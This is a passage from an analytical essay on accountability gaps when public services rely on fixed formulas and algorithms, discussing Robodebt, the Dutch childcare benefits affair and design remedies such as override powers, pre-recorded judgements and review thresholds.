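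In a hypothetical home care assessment, 100 older people give identical answers, and the formula puts them all at level 3. That level is right for 95 of them, but the other five need more help for reasons the form does not cover. Adding a question about stairs might identify two of the five. The other three have circumstances so unusual that no designer would think to ask about them, so the formula will place them too low every time.

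The bail study suggests an objection to discretion, that officials who look for exceptions often pick the wrong people. Suppose an assessor raises the care level for ten of the original 100 people, and only two of those ten needed it. Wrong results rise from 5 to 11, because eight people now get more care than they need and three still get too little. By a simple count of errors, the agency should have barred the overrides.

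But a simple count treats all errors as equally bad. Two people have escaped serious hardship, at the price of eight unnecessary budgets. If H is the harm of leaving one person with too little care and C is the cost of giving one person too much, the overrides are worthwhile when

2H > 8C, or H > 4C.

If the extra care costs a few thousand dollars and going without it would leave someone unwashed and hungry, many people would accept that trade. If the budget is fixed and the eight unnecessary increases keep others on a waiting list, C is much larger and the answer may change. A better study of assessors could replace the invented two and eight with real numbers, but it could not determine H and C, which depend partly on how much weight the public gives to preventing neglect.

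## Who answers when the system worked as intended

An agency that bars overrides, whatever its reasons, still has to deal with the people its formula fails. Suppose Mavis's home care level is too low because the formula misses the extra danger of both falling often and seeing poorly. Her answers are accurate and the program ran correctly. She wants someone to explain why she should have to manage on that level, and to raise it. There may be nobody who has to explain it, and nobody she can reach may be able to change it.

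### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. An outsider can check whether such a relationship exists, which is harder when "accountability" is used, as it often is, to mean little more than good government.

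Several things that agencies call accountability fall outside this definition. Publishing a formula is useful, but it does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consulting patients before designing a service doesn't count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens also separates accountability from control. A minister who gives an agency orders controls it, but the agency becomes accountable only when it has to justify its conduct.

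Bovens requires that consequences be possible because without them the forum only receives information. These consequences can be informal. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot punish anybody but can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Some forums can also block or amend the decision.

Mavis needs that last power most, but the definition does not require it. Bovens is concerned with what happens to the official, so a service can satisfy the definition while the person it harmed gets nothing. A Senate committee could question the minister about home care, newspapers could condemn the answers, and the minister could resign, all without changing Mavis's level. For her, there is an accountability gap when no one is both obliged to justify a harmful result and able to change it.

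### The argument that nobody answers

The argument for such a gap runs as follows:

1. The official did not choose the result.
2. The reviewer may not question the rule.
3. The designer met the specification.
4. The minister answers for the policy but not for the individual result.
5. Therefore no one is both obliged to justify this person's result and able to change it.

In Mavis's case, the duties and powers would look like this.

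| Person | What they must justify | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The answers on the form | An inaccurate answer |
| Internal reviewer | The finding that the answers and calculation were right | An inaccurate answer or a miscalculation |
| Designer | The match between program and specification | The program, if the department asks |
| Minister | The rules | The rules, for everybody |

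Nobody in the table has to justify Mavis's level, but the table leaves out courts and ombudsmen, who partly fill this gap. A court can strike down an irrational rule, as the Court of Appeal did in Danielle Johnson's case about early paydays, but few rules are irrational enough to meet that test. An ombudsman can question almost everyone in the table but can only recommend a change.

The Australian assessor did not choose the result, but the Polish counsellor could replace a profile and can therefore be asked why she let a bad one stand. The assessor does decide how to record a hesitant answer, and she should be accountable for that. If she is a nurse, she may also be accountable to what Bovens calls a professional forum, such as a disciplinary tribunal. That forum could reasonably ask why she recorded that Mavis walks unaided, but not why the recorded answers lead to level 4 rather than level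 5.

Somebody made the law that stops reviewers from questioning the rule. In aged care, officials identified the actor only as "government", which is about as vague as possible. Reviewers in a given service may well lack the power to question the rule, but a legislature can give it to them.

The premise about the designer is the weakest. A programmer who was given the specification can defend themselves by showing that the program meets it. That defence isn't open to the people who wrote the specification, who can be asked why they chose its questions, weights and cut-offs. In the liver transplant scheme, patient groups always knew which body was responsible for the five-year limit but struggled to get it changed. Still, designers can usually satisfy a forum by showing that a formula works well on average, even though this doesn't show whether it worked well in Mavis's case.

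In parliamentary systems, ministers formally answer for everything their departments do. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private. A member of parliament can also raise one constituent's case. So the premise that a minister does not answer for individual results is truer in practice than in principle. Ministers can also change results, as the Australian government did for people with motor neurone disease, but they normally do so by changing a rule for a whole group.

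The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. In most services, someone must justify the rule and someone can change it. But there may be no one who must look at Mavis's result, say whether it is right for her, and act if it isn't. A large group with the same complaint may eventually get a new rule, but someone with unusual circumstances may never get one.

### Learning machines, many hands and misplaced blame

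Three better-known problems resemble this gap, and remedies for them may not help Mavis.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that keep learning after their makers release them. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because they could predict and control what the machine would do. Matthias argued that nobody can do so for some learning machines, and that it would be unfair to blame people for behaviour they could not have foreseen. Mavis can be left with nobody to turn to even though her formula is perfectly predictable. Its equations are fixed, and the department could have worked out the level for her exact answers before anyone visited her.

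The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. Many officials work on a policy before it takes effect, committee members leave, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation itself liable, blame the person at the top, blame any member for the whole, or judge each official on what he or she did. Bovens thinks the last approach is the fairest for punishment. But all four are ways of deciding whom to blame. Even if records showed that one minister had written the whole aged care formula, the reviewer handling Mavis's case would have no more power than before.

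Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how blame can fall too heavily on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in automated systems the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the technology, even when that person had little control over it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had shaped them.

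An accountability gap and a crumple zone can easily occur together. Mavis's family may blame the assessor who sat in her kitchen, or the delegate whose signature on the letter makes it look as if someone weighed her case. But the family still has no one who can raise the level.

### Choices made before the review begins

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) explains why adding reviewers may not help. Santoro argues that many bad results come from systems that run exactly as intended, while calls for more human oversight assume that they come from malfunctions or departures from what the designers intended. By the time a reviewer sees a result, other people have already chosen the system's aims, data and trade-offs. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible results but not to those earlier choices.

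Santoro's main example is an invented city that buys a single platform to manage traffic, energy, rubbish collection and policing. The platform sends more patrols to districts with more recorded crime. The patrols then record more crime there, so the platform sends even more patrols. Investment also drifts toward neighbourhoods that already do well. No single decision looks wrong, and residents complain to elected officials long after the important choices were made in the design. Some of the faults, such as poor calibration, are administrative, but others are political because nobody with the authority ever decided how much efficiency to give up for equality.

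The city is hypothetical, so the example shows how such harm could arise, not how often it does. It also combines two problems. The first is close to Matthias's: parts of the platform adjust themselves, so no official can fully explain how it settled a trade-off. The second is Santoro's main point, which doesn't depend on self-adjustment, because a reviewer who checks answers against a printed table of points is just as far removed from the people who set the points.

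Santoro wants governments to set limits on what a system may optimise before buying it, and to award the contract only to suppliers who show that their system stays within those limits. Someone would then have to justify the rule early, when it is easy to change. This would do less for a person whom a well-justified rule fails, because that person's case would emerge only once the system was in use.

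### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is a hard test for the gap argument because almost every kind of forum examined it while it was running. It began with pilots in 2015, went online in September 2016 and continued in various forms for four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, published its findings and 57 recommendations that July. The overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

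Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Employers, however, gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used a program to compare that total with the income the person had declared. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the employer's total evenly:

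averaged income = pay reported by the employer ÷ number of fortnights in the period.

Imagine a woman who earns $13,000 in 10 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 16, when she correctly claims a benefit. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (simplified figures), the program would calculate an overpayment of

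16 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $2,800.

She actually owes nothing. The department would also have added a 10 per cent penalty, bringing her bill to $3,080.

Before Robodebt, staff used tax office data to find possible overpayments, checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left people to prove they had not been overpaid, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had got in touch, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged income. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online stage.

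The program did have malfunctions, such as counting the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department had planned the averaging, however, and the predicted savings depended on it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The program mostly followed those rules, but it produced debts with no legal basis because the Social Security Act required actual fortnightly income.

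Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. According to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*, a federal judge in 2021 gave a lower figure of about 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 had paid something. The government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion.

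### Why the objections to Robodebt failed

The earliest objection came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, they warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and its drafters said no legislation was necessary.

Staff objected next. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, an advocacy group's selection, includes the account of a whistle-blower who came forward in January 2017 and said that officers could not check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. The minister for human services dictated a response within 15 minutes of learning that a benefits worker had spoken to a journalist, but it did not address incorrect debts. The department later introduced a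 manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts during the online phase.

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and rightly asked whether it was lawful. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of why its own lawyers' warning no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the business rules accurately reflected the law. From then on, ministers and officials cited the report against anyone who doubted the scheme, including a Senate committee.

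The tribunal's experience bears most directly on the gap argument. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then handled merits review, could question the rule, and several set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in each case and looked for other evidence of that person's income, but it kept averaging everyone else's. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal would have put the reasoning on the public record. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission as saying that the Department of Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

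Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached an external review, or roughly 400 out of 794,000. Carney is not a neutral observer, having been one of the tribunal members who ruled against the scheme, but the calculation uses the court settlement and the commission's list of cases.

The averaging stopped only after two claimants sued in the Federal Court. When the first sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General then advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. A later class action settled for $112 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million.

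Individuals faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated six people referred by the royal commission. According to its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026), NACC found, on evidence from more than 40 witnesses, that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. According to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one of the two was a senior official at Social Services who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other was a senior official at Human Services who intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the cabinet submission. NACC did not refer either for criminal charges. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who had $11,500 taken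 from her bank account without warning.

Under these findings, officials are answerable for deception but not for choosing a formula that treated people as if they had earned money when they hadn't. If officials had openly proposed an equally harsh formula and obtained a law to support it, they would not have misled anyone.

Carney considers almost exactly that case, a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except the illegality. He doubts that such a scheme would have ended under the law of the time without a change of government. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a systemic problem to the department, which has three months to report what it has done. Carney welcomes this but notes that nothing guarantees a real correction and that the power is useful only if somebody brings a case. It is encouraging that, after a 2024 ruling about another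 way of assigning income to fortnights, officials suspended the recovery of affected debts fairly promptly.

Robodebt shows that reviewers can question the rule, be right, and still help only the person whose case they are reviewing. It is therefore poor evidence for the premise that reviewers are not allowed to question the rule.

### Dutch parents who had to repay everything

The Dutch state pays parents a benefit in advance toward the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. In the childcare benefits affair, the tax authority held for years that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit and had to return the whole amount for the year. The highest court for such cases upheld this rule.

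Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the mother must pay €2,000, but she can prove only €1,800. On the strict reading she owes €10,000. On a proportionate reading, she has shown €11,800 of spending, so she would be entitled to

10,000 × (11,800 ÷ 12,000) ≈ €9,833

and would owe about €167. A missing €200 thus costs her about 60 times as much under the strict reading.

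An algorithm did play a part in the affair, by helping to select families for investigation. For most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning program to flag possible fraud in childcare claims, as Cofone explains in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way. Better flagging would have changed which families officials investigated, and discrimination made being investigated far worse. But once an investigation found that the €200 was missing, the €10,000 bill came from how officials read the law.

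Parents filed objections with the tax authority, which often took very long to reply, and then appealed to the courts. The Council of State, which decides the final appeal, repeatedly held that the law left no room for a smaller repayment, and lower courts mostly followed it. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a highly critical report on the treatment of about 230 families who had used one childminding agency, and recommended compensation. A few months earlier Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had written a memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly toward those families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

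Ministers could also point to a division of labour, since the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the childcare law while the tax authority belonged to the Ministry of Finance. This is an example of the problem of many hands. But when a mother lost her appeal, the main reason was that the judges believed the law gave them no choice.

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax authority could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, and had to weigh the parent's interests before reclaiming money. Parliament had not rewritten the provisions in the meantime, so the law had apparently allowed this all along, at least as the judges now read it. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. A reviewer may therefore be unable to question a rule partly because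 of its own earlier decisions.

In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also Parliament for passing such rigid legislation and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The number of parents harmed was usually estimated at about 26,000 at the time, and by 2025 the compensation scheme had recognised roughly 40,000. Many had lost their savings, and some their homes. The government resigned in January 2021.

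The Dutch affair is closer to a true accountability gap than Robodebt was. An Australian who reached the tribunal had a good chance of getting the debt cancelled, whereas a Dutch parent could appeal to the highest competent court and still be told that the bill was correct. Some of what the tax authority did was unlawful even on the strict reading of the law, so the case is not a pure example. But for years that court interpreted the law as requiring the demand for the full €10,000.

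### Whether elections close the gap

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that there is no gap in accountability. An elected government made the rule and can change it, and voters can remove the government. On this view, somebody answers for every result the rule produces, including the unwelcome ones. They can also argue that letting officials depart from the rule would make things worse, because unelected people would then be making decisions about public money.

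The reply is strong, and the two scandals partly support it. The Robodebt commission exists because Australians elected a government in 2022 that had promised one. The Dutch government resigned, which is among the most serious political consequences possible. Elections are also much better suited than tribunals to disputes about policy, such as how much a country should spend on home care.

But voters and members of parliament can judge only the rules they know about. Even cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document that left out averaging and promised no change in how officials assessed income. The NACC cleared four people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had started the scheme. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. That may be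 fair to Morrison, but it means the minister who was supposed to answer for the policy did not know an essential fact about it.

Secrecy of this kind is still possible. The government rejected the royal commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use programs for certain important decisions, but Carney notes that they won't have to disclose how the programs work. The aged care algorithm ran for eleven months before the department published information about it.

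Elections are also slow compared with automated decisions. At 20,000 notices a week, the department could contact more than a million people in a year. The press had exposed Robodebt's main fault by January 2017. Australians returned the same government in May 2019, and the averaging continued for another six months. The result does not show that voters approved of the averaging, since each had one vote to cover every issue. The Dutch election came two months after the resignation, and the outgoing prime minister's party won it.

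The remaining difficulty would exist even if the formula were public and parliament acted quickly. Legislators can justify a rule for the cases they had in mind. The legislators who wrote the Dutch childcare law could have defended reclaiming the whole benefit from someone who had invented a childminder. It is harder to believe they considered a mother who was €200 short and decided that she should lose €10,000.

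People with motor neurone disease got their own pathway in Australia because they share a diagnosis and their illness is easy to describe to a minister. In the imagined group of 100 older people with identical answers, the three whom even a better form would miss have nothing in common except that their level is too low. No party will campaign for them, and no amendment could describe all three in advance. A minister could truthfully tell Parliament that the rule was right for the other 97, but these three would still need someone with the authority to look at their cases and decide differently.

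## Design choices that preserve discretion

Some people need an official who may depart from the formula, because no designer could have described their circumstances in advance, but many others need a better formula. A service that corrects only individual results, or only the rule, will leave a lot of people with the wrong result.

A hypothetical agency sets care levels for 10,000 people a year. For 400 of them, the formula runs correctly on accurate answers but sets the level too low. In 300 of these cases, this happens because the form has no question about stairs. The other 100 have little in common. If officials may override the formula and notice 40 per cent of the 400 cases, they help 160 people. If the agency instead adds a question about stairs, and this corrects the level for 90 per cent of the 300, it helps 270.

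| What the agency does | People helped | People still on too low a level |
|---|---|---|
| Allows overrides | 160 | 240 |
| Adds the question | 270 | 130 |
| Does both | 322 | 78 |

The last row assumes that officials notice 40 per cent of the 130 people whom the new question fails, which is another 52.

An override can help someone this week, while adding a question to the assessment requires data, testing and perhaps a change in the law. But the new question also covers people who would never have complained. The agency may not learn that a missing factor, such as stairs, matters until several officials have overridden the formula because of it.

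### A power to substitute the result, with a stated test

The escalation route in Australian aged care lets officials reopen the answers but not replace the level, so it doesn't help a person whose answers are correct. That person needs a rule specifying when an official may set a different level.

If the provision said "where appropriate", an official could justify almost any departure, and a reviewer would have nothing to check it against. A closed list of reasons would be easy to check, but it would leave out the circumstances that nobody thought of. A test somewhere between the two might let an official substitute a level if:

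- the answers are accurate and the calculation is correct;
- a specific fact about the person matters in a way that the formula ignores or counts too little;
- because of that fact, the formula's level would defeat the stated purpose of the service; and
- the new level is the smallest change that would prevent this.

Requiring accurate answers keeps ordinary mistakes out of the override records, where they would hide faults in the data. Requiring a specific fact prevents officials from overriding a result simply because they think everyone's budget is too small. It should also encourage overrides like those of the better bail judges, who gave more weight to facts such as a defendant's mental health, although the study of those judges did not test this requirement.

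The power will cost money, and officials will sometimes disagree about whether a result defeats the purpose. The legislature also has to state a purpose clear enough to apply, and it may prefer not to if its members supported the service for different reasons.

### Asking for reasons both ways

Officials who must justify only their disagreements with the computer, as the Polish job counsellors had to, have a reason to agree with it when they are short of time. The agency can remove that incentive by asking officials which facts about the person support the result they chose, whether they agree with the computer or not.

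If an official decides 40 cases a day and spends two minutes explaining each decision, she spends 80 minutes a day on explanations, however many of the software's results she accepts. Few agencies can spare that much time, and tired officials will start pasting in a stock phrase. An agency could instead require a half-minute explanation in most cases and a five-minute one in a tenth of them, which the software picks at random from acceptances and rejections alike. That takes 38 minutes a day, and rejecting a result still takes no longer than accepting one.

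The evidence for this change is indirect. The Polish counsellors were also short of time and had nervous managers, so it is unclear from their low override rate how much the unequal demand for reasons mattered. An agency could find out by requiring the same reasons for accepting a result as for overriding it in a randomly chosen half of its offices, then comparing decisions there with those in the other half.

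### Recording a judgement before the result appears

An assessor who sees the program's level first may look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to record the level she thinks is right before the program shows its own, she must form a view from what she saw and heard.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. About 200 people decided how to reduce the carbohydrate in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed a suggestion with an explanation. However, people disliked the most effective designs, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Choosing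 ingredients is very different from assessing an older person's needs, so an agency should treat these results as a reason to run its own test.

Recording the first judgement also helps the agency, because an override rate alone does not show what assessors would have decided without the program. Suppose assessors' first judgements differ from the program's result in 200 of 1,000 cases, and they override it in 50. They changed their minds in the other 150. The agency can ask experienced colleagues to judge a sample of those 150 cases without seeing either answer. If the colleagues mostly agree with the program, it was correcting the assessors' mistakes, but if they mostly agree with the first judgements, the assessors were wrongly giving way.

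Recording a judgement before seeing the formula's result takes time, and some assessors will learn to predict the result and record that instead. Others may become attached to their first view and reject good advice. The software should save the form's answers at the same moment as the judgement, and log any later correction with its reason. Otherwise an assessor who dislikes the level the formula gives could quietly change the answers until it rises.

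### Automating grants but not refusals

An agency can safely automate approvals more than refusals. In this design, a program approves applicants who clearly meet the criteria and sends everyone else to an official, who decides whether to refuse them.

The design is meant for cases like that of de Brito, a 55-year-old Brazilian farm worker with a herniated disc. Rest of World, a news site, reported that Brazil's social security system instantly turned down her claim because it had identified her as a man. In South Africa, an automated check of bank accounts rejected Brenda Mtshali, a widow with six children, more than half a dozen times, according to The Star's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?* (2025). The check looks for income above 624 rand (about US$35), and the message on her phone read only "means income source identified". A program that scans an account cannot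 easily tell wages from money that a sister sent for school shoes, but an official could ask the applicant where the money came from.

Automatic grants can also reach people who never apply. Estonia, Norway and the Slovak Republic grant child benefit automatically when a baby is born, and Canada grants some minimum pensions automatically, according to the OECD. In Spain, by contrast, more than half of the households entitled to an electricity discount do not receive it, according to CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*.

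The main drawback of sending every refusal to an official is the staff time it takes. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* explains that Brazil automated its decisions in response to a growing backlog, and some of that backlog could return. If a program approves 7,000 of 10,000 applications automatically and officials spend half an hour on each of the rest, the work takes 1,500 hours, instead of the 5,000 needed to review every application. The agency will also pay some people who do not qualify, since nobody checks the approvals. Reclaiming that money later from people who made no mistake would only delay their refusal.

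De Brito's refusal came from a wrong record, which even an official with narrow powers could correct. The design can help someone with a correct record only if the official who reviews refusals has the power to substitute a different decision. The design also fits some services badly. In home care, every level below the highest withholds some money, so almost every result is partly a refusal. The agency could issue the level automatically when it is at least as high as the assessor's recorded judgement, and send the remaining cases to a second official.

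### Choosing which cases reach a reviewer

An agency cannot review every result in depth, so it has to decide which ones get a second look. If it waits for complaints, it will mostly hear from people who are healthy, confident or well advised. It could instead let software pick out the doubtful cases, but then a small technical choice can determine how much human review takes place.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight setups of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The setups differed in, for example, the wording of the instructions and whether they included examples. Their accuracy, measured against human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 goes to a person. The rule would have sent people 0.9 per cent of the answers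 under one setup and 41.0 per cent under another. The score was not a reliable measure of the chance of being right, and in some setups the software could take the score from a point before the final answer.

When a case goes to a person only if several programs disagree, the reviewer misses every error the programs share. In Yorke's test, which used an older model to sort parliamentary questions by topic, all eight setups gave the same label to about three-quarters of the questions. Human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of those, so if the coders were right, the setups were wrong in about a fifth of the cases where they agreed. These percentages do not carry over to care assessments, but the choice of threshold matters there too, because an agency that promises human review of "low-confidence" cases has promised very little until it says how many cases that means.

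A fixed formula also cannot single out a man whose unusual problem is not on the form, because his recorded answers look ordinary. The agency might still find him through the assessor's recorded judgement, if she noticed the problem. It also needs a random sample to find cases that everyone missed.

For example, an agency reviews 1,000 of its 10,000 results because of a complaint or a disagreement, and draws another 200 at random from the remaining 9,000. If reviewers find that 4 of those 200 are wrong, the best estimate for the 9,000 is

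9,000 × 4 ÷ 200 = 180 wrong results.

With only four errors in the sample, the true number could easily be half or double that. A larger sample would give a better estimate but take more time from reviewers and from people who were content with their result.

### Rationing overrides

An agency worried about too many overrides may give each official a fixed number of them. The official must then decide whether to use one on the person in front of her or save it for someone who may need it more. *Budgeting Discretion*, by Pokharel and colleagues, works out the best way to make that choice.

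In the model, two households arrive in each period and one place is available. The standing policy gives the place to the household that is worse off. An override gives it to the other household, which makes sense only if that household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the policy already picks the household that would benefit more.

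Take two weeks and one override. In the second week the official has no reason to save it, so she uses it for any gain at all. In the first week she should use it only if the gain is at least what she can expect from keeping it. If half of cases offer a gain, and those gains average 10, then

threshold = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Suppose that a gain, when there is one, is equally likely to be 2 or 18. An official who uses her override on the first gain she sees can expect

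0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

If she follows the threshold, she uses it in the first week only for a gain of 18, which has a 25 per cent chance of turning up, and otherwise keeps it:

0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.25.

With three weeks and one override, the threshold in the first week rises to 8.25, because that is now the value of waiting. The general rule for any number of weeks and overrides is

threshold = expected future gain if she keeps this override − expected future gain if she uses it.

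Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often the best official uses overrides. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be too. Her use of overrides depends on how the gains are spread. If most are small but a few are enormous, she should wait for the rare case. If they are all fairly similar, waiting achieves little, so she should use her overrides early and routinely. In one of their two-week simulations, making very large gains more common while keeping the average gain the same reduced use in the first week by 16 per cent.

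In the model, the official sees the true gain, but real officials see only signs of it. If only one in five apparent gains of 18 is genuine and the others are worth nothing, an apparent gain of 18 is worth 3.6 on average. Keeping the override for the second week is then worth only 0.25 × 3.6 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.4, so she should use it in the first week even for a gain of 2, which she would otherwise have passed up. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the threshold could still work if officials applied it to the expected gain, but officials would then need to know how reliable their judgement is. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study seem to have made decisions worse by departing from the algorithm. A ration would limit the damage such officials do but would not improve their choices.

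A ration is also hard on the people it turns away. A household that would gain 4 from an override gets no override in the first week, while one that would gain 1 could get one in the second. This policy maximizes the total gain, but it is difficult to explain to the first household.

### What caseworkers did in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement to place households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override, the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household, and counted any other placement as an override. An upgrade was a placement in transitional housing when the tree predicted shelter, and a downgrade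 was the reverse.

Caseworkers' choices changed with the number of places available. The table shows how the odds of each kind of override changed after a week with one standard deviation more departures than usual.

| Departures in the previous week | Odds of an upgrade | Odds of a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 more from emergency shelter | 16% lower | 16% higher |
| About 4 more from transitional housing | 10% higher (weak evidence) | 19% lower |

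The odds of an override of either kind were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The model predicts such early use when gains are fairly similar.

The researchers are cautious about how far this supports their theory. They could not observe the gains, so they could not check whether caseworkers chose well. The link with free places fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials respond to scarcity. Weekend staffing could explain the Monday pattern, since households that wait until Monday may be in worse shape and so harder to place by the usual rule. The researchers also assume that overrides are strictly limited and that gains are independent of one another, whereas real limits are often loose and officials learn as they go.

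These caseworkers had no formal ration, so the data cannot show how one would work. The data do suggest that a household's chances may depend partly on the week it arrives, and an agency that introduced a ration should check whether it made the timing matter more.

### A duty to revise the rule

Overrides can keep a bad rule in place, because when officials quietly correct the worst cases, complaints fall and the agency has less reason to change the formula. People whose officials did not notice the problem stay on the wrong level. During Robodebt, the department accepted the tribunal's decisions in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

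A duty to revise needs a threshold and a deadline. The rules could say, for example, that if 20 substitutions in three months rely on the same kind of fact, the agency must either change the formula within six months or publish its reasons for keeping it by then. In the British liver scheme, a deadline would have forced someone to explain the three-year wait for corrected estimates for cancer patients, though it might not have produced them any sooner.

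Twenty overrides might all come from one generous assessor, or from a region where a charity helps people ask for them, so they do not prove that the formula is wrong. Before changing it, the agency should look at everyone in the same circumstances, including those who got no override, to see whether the formula fails them too. It should then test the new version on cases its designers did not use to build it.

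Revision has drawbacks. The agency needs statisticians, a new formula may take money from people who were counting on it, and frequent changes make a service hard to follow. An agency could reasonably save small improvements for a yearly update and act at once only when a fault puts people in danger.

### Why outsiders need the formula and the test cases

An agency may not notice a fault in its own formula, or may not want to. Outsiders can find such faults when they have something to check the formula against, as they did with Spain's electricity discount, the *bono social*.

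Electricity companies enter applicants' details in a government program called BOSCO, which checks whether they qualify. When the rules changed, Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, worked with the markets regulator to build a simple online tool that told people whether they were entitled. Some users then reported that their electricity company had turned them down even though the tool had found them entitled. In September 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code.

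The government refused, but Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and test cases, which describe types of applicant and how the program should respond to each. According to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022), these documents revealed that BOSCO tried to consult large families' tax records, even though such families qualify whatever their income. If a family had not agreed, the program returned the message "Calculation can't be performed", and the company passed that on without any public employee taking part. The program also turned down people with a widow's or widower's pension who had applied as pensioners, even if their low income entitled them to the discount.

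These were malfunctions when measured against the regulations. But BOSCO seems to have done what its design documents described, so a reviewer who checked it only against those documents would have found nothing wrong. Civio found the faults because it could compare the law, the design and what happened to real applicants.

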